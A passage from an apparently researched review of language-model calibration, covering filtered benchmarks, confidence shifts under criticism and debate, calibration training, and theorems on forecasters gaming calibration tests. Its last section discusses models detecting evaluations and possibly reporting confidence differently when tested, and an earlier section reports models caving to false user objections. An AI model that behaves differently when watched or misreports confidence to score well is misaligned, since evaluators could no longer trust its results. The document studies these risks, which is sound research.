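*HLE-Verified* (2026) measured how such mistakes affect calibration by testing Gemini 3 Pro before and after correcting faulty questions. On the corrected questions, Gemini's accuracy rose from 19% to 49% and its calibration error fell from 74 to 45 points. Over the whole exam, its calibration error fell from 56 to 49 points. Faulty questions therefore accounted for a noticeable part of Gemini's apparent overconfidence, but most of it remained after the corrections.

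### SimpleQA

SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions that Kalai and colleagues used to test penalties for wrong answers, has a milder filter. According to *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), question writers saw answers from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one answer was wrong. A question that a model answers correctly 95% of the time has a 19% chance of producing an error in four attempts, while one it answers correctly half the time has a 94% chance. The filter therefore removes most of the questions that GPT-4 reliably gets right but keeps many that it sometimes gets right.

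Declining to answer didn't count as an error, so the filter also favoured questions where the models guessed. This may have made the models look more overconfident than a filter that selected only for missing knowledge would have.

A model can look much more overconfident on filtered questions than on an ordinary test. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* tested GPT-4o on 100 questions from each of two sets. On Natural Questions, which come from real web searches, its confidence was 77% and its accuracy 74%. On SimpleQA, its confidence was 87% and its accuracy 31%. The filter helps to explain the low accuracy, but GPT-4o was also more confident on SimpleQA, when it should have been less confident about questions such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010.

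Wei and colleagues tested Anthropic's models on SimpleQA to check whether it was hard only for OpenAI's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 29% right, compared with 38% for GPT-4o, so the questions were hard for it too. But Claude declined to answer 35% of the questions, while GPT-4o declined only 1%. Claude was right on 45% of the questions it attempted, compared with 38% for GPT-4o.

The researchers also measured calibration in two ways. Every model they asked to state its confidence overstated it. But when they asked o1-preview each question 100 times, the share of runs that gave its most common answer roughly matched how often that answer was right. Both measurements used the same questions, so the filter alone can't explain why o1-preview overstated its confidence.

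More recent models still attempt too many of these questions. Without the hallucination check, the four models in the 2026 *Nature* experiment scored below zero when each wrong answer lost three points, so fewer than 75% of their answers were right.

### What a filtered test can still measure

A filtered test is a poor guide to how overconfident a model is on ordinary questions, but it can still measure discrimination. If the filter depends only on whether an answer was right, it doesn't change how confidence is distributed among the right answers or among the wrong ones. If you keep all of answerer B's errors and a random quarter of its successes, B looks much more overconfident, but its AUROC is still 0.79. If writers look for confident errors, AUROC falls because the wrong answers they keep have higher confidence than B's wrong answers overall.

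Filtered tests are also useful for comparing two models with similar accuracy, such as the two that scored 46% on HLE, or two ways of measuring one model's confidence, as with o1-preview. And they provide examples of confident errors, which developers can study even if the test can't measure how common they are.

Comparing models with people is harder when writers tune the questions only against a model, as they did for the quizbowl matches of Sung and colleagues. This makes the model look overconfident, just as choosing questions that people had failed would make people look overconfident.

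### How to choose fairer questions

The simplest remedy is to draw questions at random from a defined collection, such as comparisons between all pairs of large cities, or the questions that users ask a particular chatbot. Users' questions are better for deciding how far to trust that chatbot, since the result will reflect the mix of easy and hard questions they ask.

If researchers need a harder test, they can record how many questions they discard. In the example with 1,000 questions, counting each right answer they keep four times gives 800 right answers out of 1,000, the true accuracy of 80%. HLE and SimpleQA can't be corrected this simply, because people also wrote, revised and chose the questions with the models' failures in mind.

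People should check the answers independently, especially when filtering has raised the share of wrong ones. For SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues had a second person answer every question without seeing the first person's answer, and kept only the questions on which the two agreed. A third person then answered 1,000 of those, and the researchers estimated from the results that about 3% of the questions were faulty. This works for facts that people can look up, but checking a research-level question may take several experts.

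Researchers can also filter questions with models they don't plan to test. This reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because models share many gaps in knowledge, as the example's second model showed. Models from different companies, or much older ones, probably share fewer gaps with the models under test. Testing several models that weren't used for filtering also helps show how far the bias extends.

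Finally, researchers can compare models at the same level of accuracy. Otherwise, a score may reflect how often a model is right more than how well it judges itself. *Knowing More About Questions Can Help* (2021) gives an example from a related task, where a program predicts whether each of a model's answers is right. One model got only 25.5% of its questions right, so a program could have been correct 74.5% of the time by labelling every answer wrong, without assessing any of them.

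LifeEval comes close to a matched comparison, because the reasoning and chat models were right almost equally often on the same questions. When accuracy differs, researchers can give the weaker model an easier set. But they have to judge difficulty from other models' or people's results, because choosing questions by whether the tested model got them right would bring back the bias they are trying to remove.

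## How confidence changes under distraction, disagreement and unfamiliar subjects

A model's confidence can change with the circumstances even when the question stays the same. The question might come with a list of wrong answers or be worded slightly differently, or a user might disagree with the model's first answer. In each case, confidence should change only as much as the new evidence warrants.

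For a question with two options, probability theory says exactly how far that is. Suppose your confidence in your answer is p, and an adviser who is right with probability a picks the other option. If your mistakes and the adviser's are independent, your new confidence should be

$$\frac{p(1-a)}{p(1-a) + (1-p)a}.$$

If you are 80% confident in one of two options and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other, your confidence should fall to 63%. If the adviser agrees with you, it should rise to 90%. An adviser who is right half the time provides no information, so your confidence should stay at 80% whichever option they pick.

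### Criticism and the first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, compared Google's Gemma 3 12B with this benchmark. They asked it to choose between two latitudes for each of 2,000 cities and measured its confidence by token probabilities, adjusted to improve calibration. They then told Gemma that another model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, had answered the same question. This fictional adviser agreed with Gemma, disagreed or had its answer hidden. The researchers left Gemma's own first answer visible in half the trials and replaced it with "xx" in the other half.

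Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden, but in only 13.1% when it was visible. Even when the adviser's answer was hidden, so Gemma had no new information, seeing its own answer made it overconfident by 21 points. This effect disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different model, so Gemma wasn't just favouring any answer that appeared in the conversation.

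Gemma also overreacted to disagreement. When its first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence an average of 2.58 times as far as it should have, while agreeing advice moved it only about 1.1 times as far. In the example above, a drop 2.58 times as large as it should be would take confidence from 80% to 37%, enough to reverse the answer.

The points at which Gemma switched answers show the same thing. When a model and its adviser disagree on a two-option question, exactly one is right, so the model should switch only if its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. This holds even if the two tend to make the same mistakes.

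| Adviser's accuracy | Switching is warranted below | Gemma usually switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The first row is the clearest evidence of overreaction. The prompt said that 50% accuracy was random chance, yet an adviser with that accuracy could still reverse answers in which Gemma had 75% confidence.

When Gemma could see its own answer and the adviser disagreed, the two errors partly cancelled out and left it overconfident by 9 points. A test that used only this condition would have made Gemma look fairly well calibrated and missed both errors. GPT-4o and o1-preview, OpenAI models from 2024, also tended to keep an answer they could see, and GPT-4o, like Gemma, gave opposing advice too much weight.

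Researchers can't run the same experiment on people, because people remember their first answers. In the closest human experiment that Kumaran and colleagues cite, people first judged which way a field of dots was moving, then estimated the exact direction. Their estimates were biased towards their first judgment, much as Gemma favoured its own answer. But Gemma gave extra weight to opposing evidence, while people tend to give it to evidence that agrees with them.

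Later research suggests that models still give way to criticism. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (2026) describes a study backed by UNESCO and UCL in which every model eventually abandoned correct answers about the climate when users kept objecting. The result doesn't show how far each model's confidence fell at each step. A model that gives way to any objection will also abandon its wrong answers, so a good test should challenge both right and wrong answers and tell the model how reliable the challenger is.

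### Two opponents who both expect to win

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models debate each other on six policy questions, in 60 debates of three rounds each. After writing each speech, a model placed a private bet from 0 to 100 on its chance of winning.

Only one side can win a debate, so the two sides' true chances of winning add up to 100%. Two debaters might still both reasonably say 60% if each knew something the other didn't. But half of all debaters lose, so over many debates a calibrated group's bets must average 50%. The researchers could therefore measure overconfidence without deciding who had won.

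The models' average bet that they would win rose from 72.9% after the opening speeches to 83.3% after the closing ones. Since only one side wins each debate, the average should have been 50%, so their overconfidence grew from 23 points to 33. In 37 of the 60 debates, both sides bet 75% or more, so only 37 of those 74 bets were right. Even if every winner in the other 23 debates had also bet that much and every loser had bet less, only 60 of 97 such bets, or 62%, would have been right.

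When a model placed a bet, it had always seen one more of its own speeches than of its opponent's. This might have raised its confidence, although a calibrated debater would allow for this imbalance. It can't easily explain why confidence kept rising, because the imbalance was most extreme in the first round, when the model had seen nothing from its opponent.

The models were also overconfident when they debated copies of themselves. They were told that their opponent was equally capable, but their average bet rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When they were explicitly told that their chance of winning was 50%, the average began at 50.0% and rose to 57.1%. Stating the odds corrected the first bets but only reduced the later rise.

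These results may differ from Gemma's overreaction to criticism because debaters can see their own earlier speeches. Gemma, too, became overconfident when its first answer stayed visible. Debaters are also told to defend one side, which may affect their bets. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

For a human comparison, Prasad and Nguyen cite a 2007 study of college debaters, whose average confidence was 65%. The students' confidence varied much more than the models', with a standard deviation of 35 points compared with 8. But the students weren't in the same debates, and the comparison covers only the models' opening bets, so it doesn't show whether people also become more confident as a debate goes on.

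### Adding wrong answers to the question

People become less overconfident when they consider alternatives to their answer. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, tested whether a similar approach works on nine models. Each model answered factual questions from three sets, first without options and then with the right answer listed among three plausible wrong ones. These are the results for GPT-4o:

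| Question set | Accuracy without options | Accuracy with options | ECE without options | ECE with options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (hard) | 35% | 73% | 45.0 points | 3.7 points |
| FaVIQ (moderate) | 56% | 81% | 31.5 points | 3.6 points |
| TriviaQA (easy) | 90% | 96% | 7.1 points | 8.3 points |

Calibration on SimpleQA improves greatly with answer options, mostly because the task is easier. The list contains the right answer, so random guessing would get 25%. If nearly all of GPT-4o's calibration error on SimpleQA was overconfidence, its average confidence hardly changed, from about 80% without options to 77% with them. The gap between confidence and accuracy would then have closed because accuracy rose by 38 points.

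Calibration got slightly worse on TriviaQA. Chhikara attributes this to inflated confidence, but that can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o must have been underconfident on some answers. It got 95.6% of the questions right, so if its confidence had been 100% on every answer, its calibration error would have been only 4.4 points, not 8.3.

The wrong options misled some models. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, got about 366 SimpleQA questions right without answer options, but got 109 of those wrong when given the options. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

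Researchers could isolate the effect on confidence by asking the model for an answer and its confidence, then showing it alternatives and asking how confident it is in the same answer. Because the answer would stay the same, its accuracy couldn't change, and any improvement in calibration would come from the change in confidence. Chhikara didn't test people, but the same test would work on them.

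### Rewording the question or asking it again

Rewording a request without changing its meaning shouldn't change a model's confidence in an answer, because it provides no evidence about whether the answer is right. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked models from two families how confident they were in fixed answers to 100 trivia questions, using several equivalent requests. The wording changed the reported confidence by 4 to 8 points on average. If a system had accepted only answers with at least 80% confidence, the rewording would have changed its decision on 4% to 9% of the answers.

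Deliberate changes can do much more damage. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, looked for changes that would lower a model's stated confidence, mostly in GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 3 model. Changes to users' questions that were meant to preserve their meaning cut average confidence by up to 30% and often altered the answers, including many that had been right. Most of the defences tested had little effect or made things worse.

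Those figures show how much someone could disrupt a model on purpose, and ordinary rewording would usually have a smaller effect. The models are also old, and neither study compared them with people. Researchers could make that comparison by giving different wordings to different people and comparing their average confidence.

Answers can also change when the same question is repeated. For its 2026 report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff scored the answers to 22 questions by hand and found a handful of clear inconsistencies, including a case where one model stopped giving a coherent answer. Chatbots also sometimes presented outdated information as current.

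If a chatbot is right on six days out of seven and can't identify the day it's wrong, its confidence should be about 86% every day. Someone who asks once and gets an answer with no stated confidence can't see that uncertainty. Some changes in the answer are justified, however, because the facts may have changed or the chatbot may have found a better source. Researchers therefore have to check the right answer each day, as well as whether the chatbot repeated itself. People are hard to test this way because they would remember what they said the day before.

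Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* measures how often models get easy questions right every time. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the best model scores 92.4%. The standard is strict. A model that is right 99.9% of the time would still get about one question in ten wrong at least once if it had to answer each question 100 times. Yet if it gave every answer with 100% confidence, its calibration error would be only 0.1 percentage points, so good calibration doesn't guarantee this kind of reliability.

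### Training with a scoring rule

Developers can also try to train a model to state more accurate confidence figures. RLCR, the method from *Beyond Binary Rewards*, gives the model 1 point for a right answer and subtracts its Brier score. The model therefore scores best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its actual confidence in it.

A logarithmic penalty wouldn't always encourage this. If a model's best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right, the model could score higher by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. That answer would score zero, while an honest attempt would lose points on average.

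The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that required information from two paragraphs. They removed one of these paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other question sets covering subjects such as trivia, mathematics and science. Below, "ordinary training" means reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers.

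| Model | Accuracy, trained task | ECE, trained task | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points | 0.54 |
| Ordinary training | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points | 0.68 |

After ordinary training, the model's calibration errors were almost exactly what they would have been if it had claimed 100% confidence in every answer. Its AUROC of 0.50 is also consistent with constant confidence, since it means that the model's confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on the trained task with little loss of accuracy. In a separate experiment on mathematics, RLCR reduced the error from 26 points to 10.

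Some of the benefit carried over to other tasks, where RLCR halved the original model's error to 21 points, though that is still large. AUROC also improved, so RLCR did more than lower every confidence figure. The people Lichtenstein and Fischhoff trained also kept only part of their skill on other tasks, but the tasks and measures are too different to compare how much people and models retained.

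### What carries over to a new subject

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, investigated what this kind of training teaches. They trained ten small open models, each with a probe attached, to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. Accuracy was the probability a model gave to the right option. The questions covered arithmetic, medicine and a range of academic subjects, and the researchers held some topics out of training for testing.

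Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on the test topics. Part of this difference may come from using a probe instead of stated confidence.

Yax and colleagues then compared the predictions with output consistency, which measures how strongly a model favours one option over the others, whether or not that option is right. With M options, it is

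$$1 - \frac{H}{\log_2 M},$$

where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the options. Consistency is 0 if the model gives every option the same probability and 1 if it always picks the same one.

Qwen3.5-9B was trained on 18 medical categories and tested on three others: ophthalmology, physiology and skin. Its predictions of its own accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with the consistency of its answers and 0.81 with their accuracy. It often predicted high accuracy on questions where it almost always chose the same wrong answer. Its predictions never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, although its accuracy on many questions was lower.

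Arithmetic gave the opposite result, with predictions correlating more closely with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The test topic, easy multiplication, was very close to training topics such as easy addition and harder multiplication. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on medical or academic questions, their predictions again followed consistency more closely than accuracy. Across all the tests, predictions tended to follow consistency more when the questions were less like the training questions.

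A likely reason is that a model can detect how strongly it favours an option on any question, but it needs questions with known answers to learn how often the options it favours are right. Learning how accurate it is in arithmetic does little to help it estimate its accuracy in medicine.

This could also explain why RLCR worked less well on new tasks, but nobody has tested that. RLCR's models reason before stating their confidence, whereas these models predicted their accuracy without reasoning. Larger models may also behave differently.

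### Why consistent errors go unflagged

Suppose a model gives 97% probability to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88 whichever option is correct, but its accuracy on the question is 97% if the favourite is right and 1% if it is wrong. A confidence figure based only on consistency can't distinguish these two cases.

Suppose the model answers 100 familiar questions this consistently, with 95% confidence in each answer, and gets 95 right. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated. If it answers 100 questions about an unfamiliar subject just as consistently and with the same confidence, but gets only 60 right, it is overconfident by 35 percentage points.

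Consistent errors, where a model repeats the same wrong answer, aren't rare. Meyer and colleagues took two models' trivia answers and compared each with three more from the same model to the same question. All three matched the original in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. The models' stated confidence separated right from wrong answers much better than this agreement did, with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94 compared with 0.77 and 0.79. Stated confidence can therefore be a better guide than agreement to whether an answer is right, at least on trivia, although 17 errors are too few for a precise comparison.

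A test of calibration training should therefore include subjects far from the training questions. Holding back one category isn't enough if the training covers similar ones, as the arithmetic results show. Researchers should also ask each question several times and report calibration and AUROC separately for the questions on which the model always gives the same answer. If AUROC is close to 0.5 on those questions, the model's confidence can't identify its consistent errors, however good its overall score is. The answer key must come from an independent source, because grading by agreement among the model's answers would count these errors as correct.

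People may have the same weakness. Yax and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Caziot and Mamassian, which found that people's confidence in what they see follows the consistency of their judgments more closely than their accuracy. But that study concerned perception and defined consistency as the chance of giving the same answer again. Researchers could compare people with models directly by training people with feedback in one subject and testing their confidence in another, using the same questions for people and models.

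## Whether a forecaster without knowledge can pass a calibration test

People who write adversarial questions fix the answers before the tested model states its confidence. Statisticians have studied a harsher opponent, which chooses each outcome to make the forecaster look bad. A forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can still be calibrated against this opponent, so good calibration is weaker evidence of knowledge than it seems.

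### Why a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

Dawid began with a forecaster who gives a probability each day for the next day, knowing everything that has happened so far. He proved that if the forecaster's probabilities are coherent, the forecaster must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. Coherent probabilities obey the laws of probability, so nobody can combine bets at those odds into a guaranteed loss for the forecaster.

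Suppose that each day the forecaster names a temperature they think tomorrow's high is equally likely to be above or below. They are then treating each day as a fair coin toss, whatever happened before. If the high is above the named temperature on 80% of days over a long period, then something has happened that the forecaster considered practically impossible.

The theorem covers any selection of days, as long as each day is chosen before its weather is known. The proof treats the difference between outcome and forecast as winnings in a fair game. After n days the total winnings are typically no larger than about √n, so the average difference shrinks towards zero.

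Dawid found this result troubling because real forecasters are often miscalibrated, and no realistic forecaster would be certain of being well calibrated. If it rains on only 20% of the days to which a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, the sensible response is to start saying 20%. But a coherent forecaster already accounted for that record when they said 30%, so they can't correct the figure without becoming incoherent. Dawid concluded that people should treat their own probabilities as tentatively as those of a statistical system, and change them when they fail. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane objected that no finite record can contradict a claim about the infinitely long run.

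### An opponent that defeats every fixed rule

Expecting to be calibrated doesn't make a forecaster calibrated. Dawid doubted that any coherent method could be calibrated for every possible sequence of weather, and Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none could. Oakes imagined an opponent, Nature, that sees each forecast and then sets a different probability of rain, for example by adding 50 percentage points to any forecast of 50% or less.

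Dawid gave a different proof, which *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) builds on. In its simplest form, Nature makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise. It then always rains after a forecast of 30%, which is 70 points too low, and never rains after a forecast of 50%, which is 50 points too high. Every fixed rule therefore has a calibration error of at least 50 points. Nature can choose the whole sequence of weather at the start, because anyone who knows a fixed rule can work out all its forecasts in advance.

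### How randomising defeats the opponent

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, showed that a forecaster who knows no meteorology can pass a calibration test by choosing forecasts partly at random. Their method is almost certain to be calibrated in the long run on any sequence of weather. This holds even if an adversary who knows the method and every past forecast picks the weather, as long as the adversary picks each day's weather before the forecaster makes that day's random choice.

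Foster and Vohra's survey *Calibration* (2011) gives a short proof that a forecaster without knowledge can pass a calibration test. It treats forecasting as a game against Nature in which the forecaster's loss is the calibration error, and it limits the forecasts to a fixed list, such as multiples of 1%. If Nature had to announce its strategy first, including the probabilities behind any random choices, the forecaster could calculate the true chance of rain each day, round it to the nearest figure on the list, and be nearly calibrated. The minimax theorem, a basic result of game theory, implies that the order of the announcements doesn't matter in a game like this if both sides can randomise. The forecaster therefore has a random strategy that does just as well without any announcement.

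This proves that a method exists but doesn't provide one. A later method of Foster's, as *Faster online calibration without randomization* (2022) describes it, chooses at random between two neighbouring forecasts. In a simple version, the forecaster can say 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. For each figure, they keep a tally of how many more rainy days there were than expected when they said it. A rainy day at 40% adds 0.6 to that figure's tally, and a dry day subtracts 0.4. They then find two neighbouring figures where the lower one has been too low (a tally of +L) and the higher one too high (a tally of −U), and say the lower one with probability U/(L + U). If both tallies are zero, they toss a fair coin.

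In the run below, the weather depends on these probabilities. It rains if the forecaster is at least 50% likely to say 40%, and stays dry otherwise. The random numbers are successive pairs of decimal digits of π (14, 15, 92 and so on), so anyone can repeat the run.

| Day | Chance of saying 40% | Weather | Forecast | Tally for 40% | Tally for 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Rain | 40% | +0.6 | 0 |
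| 2 | 0% | Dry | 60% | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 50% | Rain | 60% | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 25% | Dry | 60% | +0.6 | −0.8 |
| 5 | 57% | Rain | 40% | +1.2 | −0.8 |
| 6 | 40% | Dry | 60% | +1.2 | −1.4 |
| 7 | 54% | Rain | 60% | +1.2 | −1.0 |
| 8 | 45% | Dry | 40% | +0.8 | −1.0 |

After 50 days, it has rained on 16 of the 29 days forecast at 40% and on 8 of the 21 forecast at 60%. The calibration error is 18 points, compared with at least 50 for any fixed rule. In the long run the error falls to about 10 points, because it rains on about half the days at either forecast. If the two forecasts were 2 points apart instead of 20, the error would settle at about 1 point.

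The method works because Nature's choice cancels out. Write p and q for the lower and higher forecasts, and y for the weather (1 for rain, 0 for dry). Apart from a small term that never exceeds 1, the expected daily change in the sum of the squared tallies is

$$2\left[\frac{U}{L+U}\,L\,(y-p)-\frac{L}{L+U}\,U\,(y-q)\right]=\frac{2LU}{L+U}\,(q-p).$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain y, so it is the same whether or not it rains. It depends on the gap between the two forecasts, which the forecaster can make as small as they like.

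This kind of calibration takes a long time to achieve. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (2026) gives Foster and Vohra's limit on total error over T days as proportional to T^(2/3), so halving the average error can take eight times as many days. Researchers have since shown that a somewhat faster rate is possible.

### Stricter tests

The forecaster in this run has no discrimination. It rains less often on the days they call more likely to be wet. Foster and Hart (2023) give a simpler case, in which it rains every other day. A forecaster who says 100% on the wet days and 0% on the dry days is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who always says 50%.

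A tester could expose the second forecaster by checking odd and even days separately. But this check fails if the weather alternates between two wet days and two dry ones, because it then rains on half the odd days and half the even ones. The tester would then have to check the days that follow two dry days, when it always rains. Foster and Vohra's survey describes a proof that adding such checks is never enough, because a randomising forecaster can, in the long run, be calibrated on all the checks that a computer program could carry out.

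Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extended this result beyond calibration. Suppose a test gives its verdict after a set number of days and passes anyone who states the true probabilities at least 95% of the time, whatever those probabilities are. Then someone who knows nothing can also pass it at least 95% of the time, on any sequence of weather. A forecaster who was told the true probabilities could pass this often by repeating them, and the minimax theorem again shows that a forecaster can do as well without being told. Keeping the test secret doesn't prevent this, because a random choice among such tests also meets Sandroni's conditions.

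These theorems don't limit how much computation the ignorant forecaster needs. The survey describes a test by Lance Fortnow and Vohra in which the sequence of outcomes spells out a large number followed by its factors. The test fails forecasters who don't give high probability to the correct factors. Checking the factors is quick, but passing without knowledge would require an efficient way to factor large numbers, which probably doesn't exist for ordinary computers. An ignorant forecaster that can pass a simple test in theory may therefore need too much computation to pass it in practice.

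### When a test can detect ignorance

One solution is to ask for more than the forecasts. *Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) reports that there are tests an ignorant forecaster can't pass, but that they must use predictions that depend on data nobody has seen yet. For example, if two forecasters both say 70% for Tuesday after a dry Monday, the tester would also ask what each would have said after a wet one. Shmaya proved that an ignorant forecaster can pass essentially any test that uses only the announced forecasts and the outcomes. Even with the extra predictions, an ignorant forecaster may take an extremely long time to fail.

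A tester who knows something about how the world works can also better identify ignorant forecasters. In one such test, the tester assumes that the data follow a learnable pattern, and the forecaster must name a date by which they will have learned enough to predict long-run frequencies accurately. An ignorant forecaster can't pass, but the test may wrongly fail a knowledgeable one if the assumption is false.

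The most practical solution is to compare forecasters with each other. Foster and Vohra describe a test by Feinberg and Stewart that checks each forecaster's calibration separately for each forecast the other makes. Suppose it rains every other day, and one forecaster always says 50% while the other correctly says 100% or 0%. The first forecaster is off by 50 percentage points both on the days the other says 100% and on the days the other says 0%. A proper scoring rule such as the Brier score also ranks the informed forecaster first. But the score can't show whether a forecaster without a rival is informed, because the best achievable score depends on how predictable the weather is, which the tester doesn't know.

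Comparing rival forecasters works only if one of them is informed. Olszewski and Sandroni later showed that if none of them knows the truth, they can all pass the test with false forecasts, even without coordinating.

### How knowledgeable forecasters can improve their score by misreporting

A forecaster who does know the probabilities may get a lower calibration error by misreporting them. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with days in groups of three. The first day has a 50% chance of rain, the second is always dry and the third is always wet. An honest forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%. Over 100 such groups, the number of wet first days will typically differ from 50 by about four, which gives a calibration error of 1.3 percentage points from luck alone.

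Suppose a forecaster knows that in each group of three days the second will be dry and the third wet, but can't predict the first. They can strategically bring their calibration error down to zero. They say 50% on the first day. If it rains, they say 50% again on the second day, although they know it will be dry. If the first day is dry, they say 50% again on the third day, although they know it will be wet. Each group then has one wet day and one dry day at 50%, so the forecaster looks perfectly calibrated. But they have hidden what they knew on a third of the days, which doubles their Brier score from 0.083 to 0.167.

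Haghtalab and colleagues prove that this incentive to misreport exists for any long series of independent events whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, when researchers use a smoothed measure of calibration error. If it has rained on more than half the days marked 50%, a forecaster who believes today's chance is only 45% can still say 50% to bring the observed rate closer to 50%.

Forecasters can also improve their calibration scores by misreporting, without looking at past results. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) proves that, for several common measures including ECE with and without bins, reporting the average of your probabilities on every question never gives a worse result than reporting each probability honestly. Suppose someone's honest probabilities for 100 events are all different and lie between 40% and 60%. If researchers group events by the exact probability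 reported, each group has one event and the ECE is about 50 points. Reporting 50% every time would typically lower it to about 4 points.

Proper scoring rules remove this incentive, but they don't measure calibration alone. Haghtalab and colleagues wanted a calibration measure that also rewards honesty. They started from the smooth calibration error,

$$\max_f \sum_{t} f(p_t)\,(x_t-p_t),$$

where p_t is the forecast and x_t the outcome. This is the most someone could have won by betting against the forecaster at the stated odds, with a stake f between −1 and 1 that changes only gradually with the forecast. Their measure, called SSCE, includes each day with probability one half, calculates this error on the days included, and averages the result over all possible selections.

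Offsetting an earlier miss works poorly under SSCE, because a selection of days may include the miss but not the day meant to balance it. An honest forecaster's expected error is at most a fixed multiple of the lowest that any strategy could achieve. Misreporting can therefore still lower the expected error, but its advantage can't grow without limit as it can under ECE. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) notes that U-calibration, which concerns the decisions people base on forecasts, lacks this guarantee. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* proposes a measure under which honesty gives the best expected result.

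### What carries over to testing models

Most tests of language models use questions with fixed answers, and the model answers each one in a new conversation without learning how it did. No opponent changes the answers in response to the model's confidence, so the result that every fixed rule can be 50 points off doesn't apply. The model also can't use Foster and Vohra's method or offset past misses, because both require knowing the outcome of each forecast before making the next. These strategies become possible when a model receives continuous feedback, as it might in a long forecasting tournament or a series of paid tasks.

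Dawid's theorem also depends on feedback. According to *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982), a coherent forecaster who gets no feedback and sees a set of events as interchangeable expects to be calibrated on them only if they also see the events as independent. Suppose 50 questions all depend on which of two naming conventions the answer key follows, and a model is 80% sure which one it is. Saying 80% on every question is reasonable, but the model will get all 50 right or all 50 wrong, so its calibration error will be either 20 or 80 points. A fair test therefore needs questions from many unrelated subjects.

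Averaging still works on a fixed set of questions because it needs no feedback. A developer who chose among versions of a model by ECE alone could, without any intent to deceive, pick one that had learned to give nearly the same confidence every time. Selecting or training models with a proper scoring rule avoids the problem.

Comparing rival forecasters also works well for AI models. Suppose A and B gave the same 100 answers, A was 70% confident in each, and 70 were correct. A's calibration error is zero overall. But B gave 95% to 60 of the answers, and 90% of those were correct, so A's 70% was 20 points too low for them. B gave 40% to the other 40, and 40% of those were correct, so A's 70% was 30 points too high. Researchers can also ask a model for forecasts under many invented histories, each in a new conversation, which makes tests that rely on such forecasts easier to run on models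 than on people.

### Models that recognise a test

A model might also report its confidence differently when it detects that researchers are testing it. In November 2026, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card*, a safety report on two new models. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among the report's highlights that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting that it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra had. OpenAI uses the broader term "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario it has been given. OpenAI says metagaming isn't harmful in itself but may not stay visible in the model's written reasoning.

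Good calibration on a test that a model recognises may not carry over to ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes a similar point about alignment tests, warning that finding no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. None of this is evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra misreports its confidence. A model can recognise a test and still answer honestly, and it has no reason to misreport if it knows that a proper scoring rule applies.

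Researchers could check whether a model states different confidence when tested by asking it the same questions twice, once as an obvious test and once as part of an ordinary request. If it got 80% right both times but stated 80% confidence in the test and 95% in the ordinary request, the test would not reveal its 15 points of overconfidence in ordinary use. They would need several wordings of each version, because Meyer and colleagues found that rewording alone can change stated confidence.
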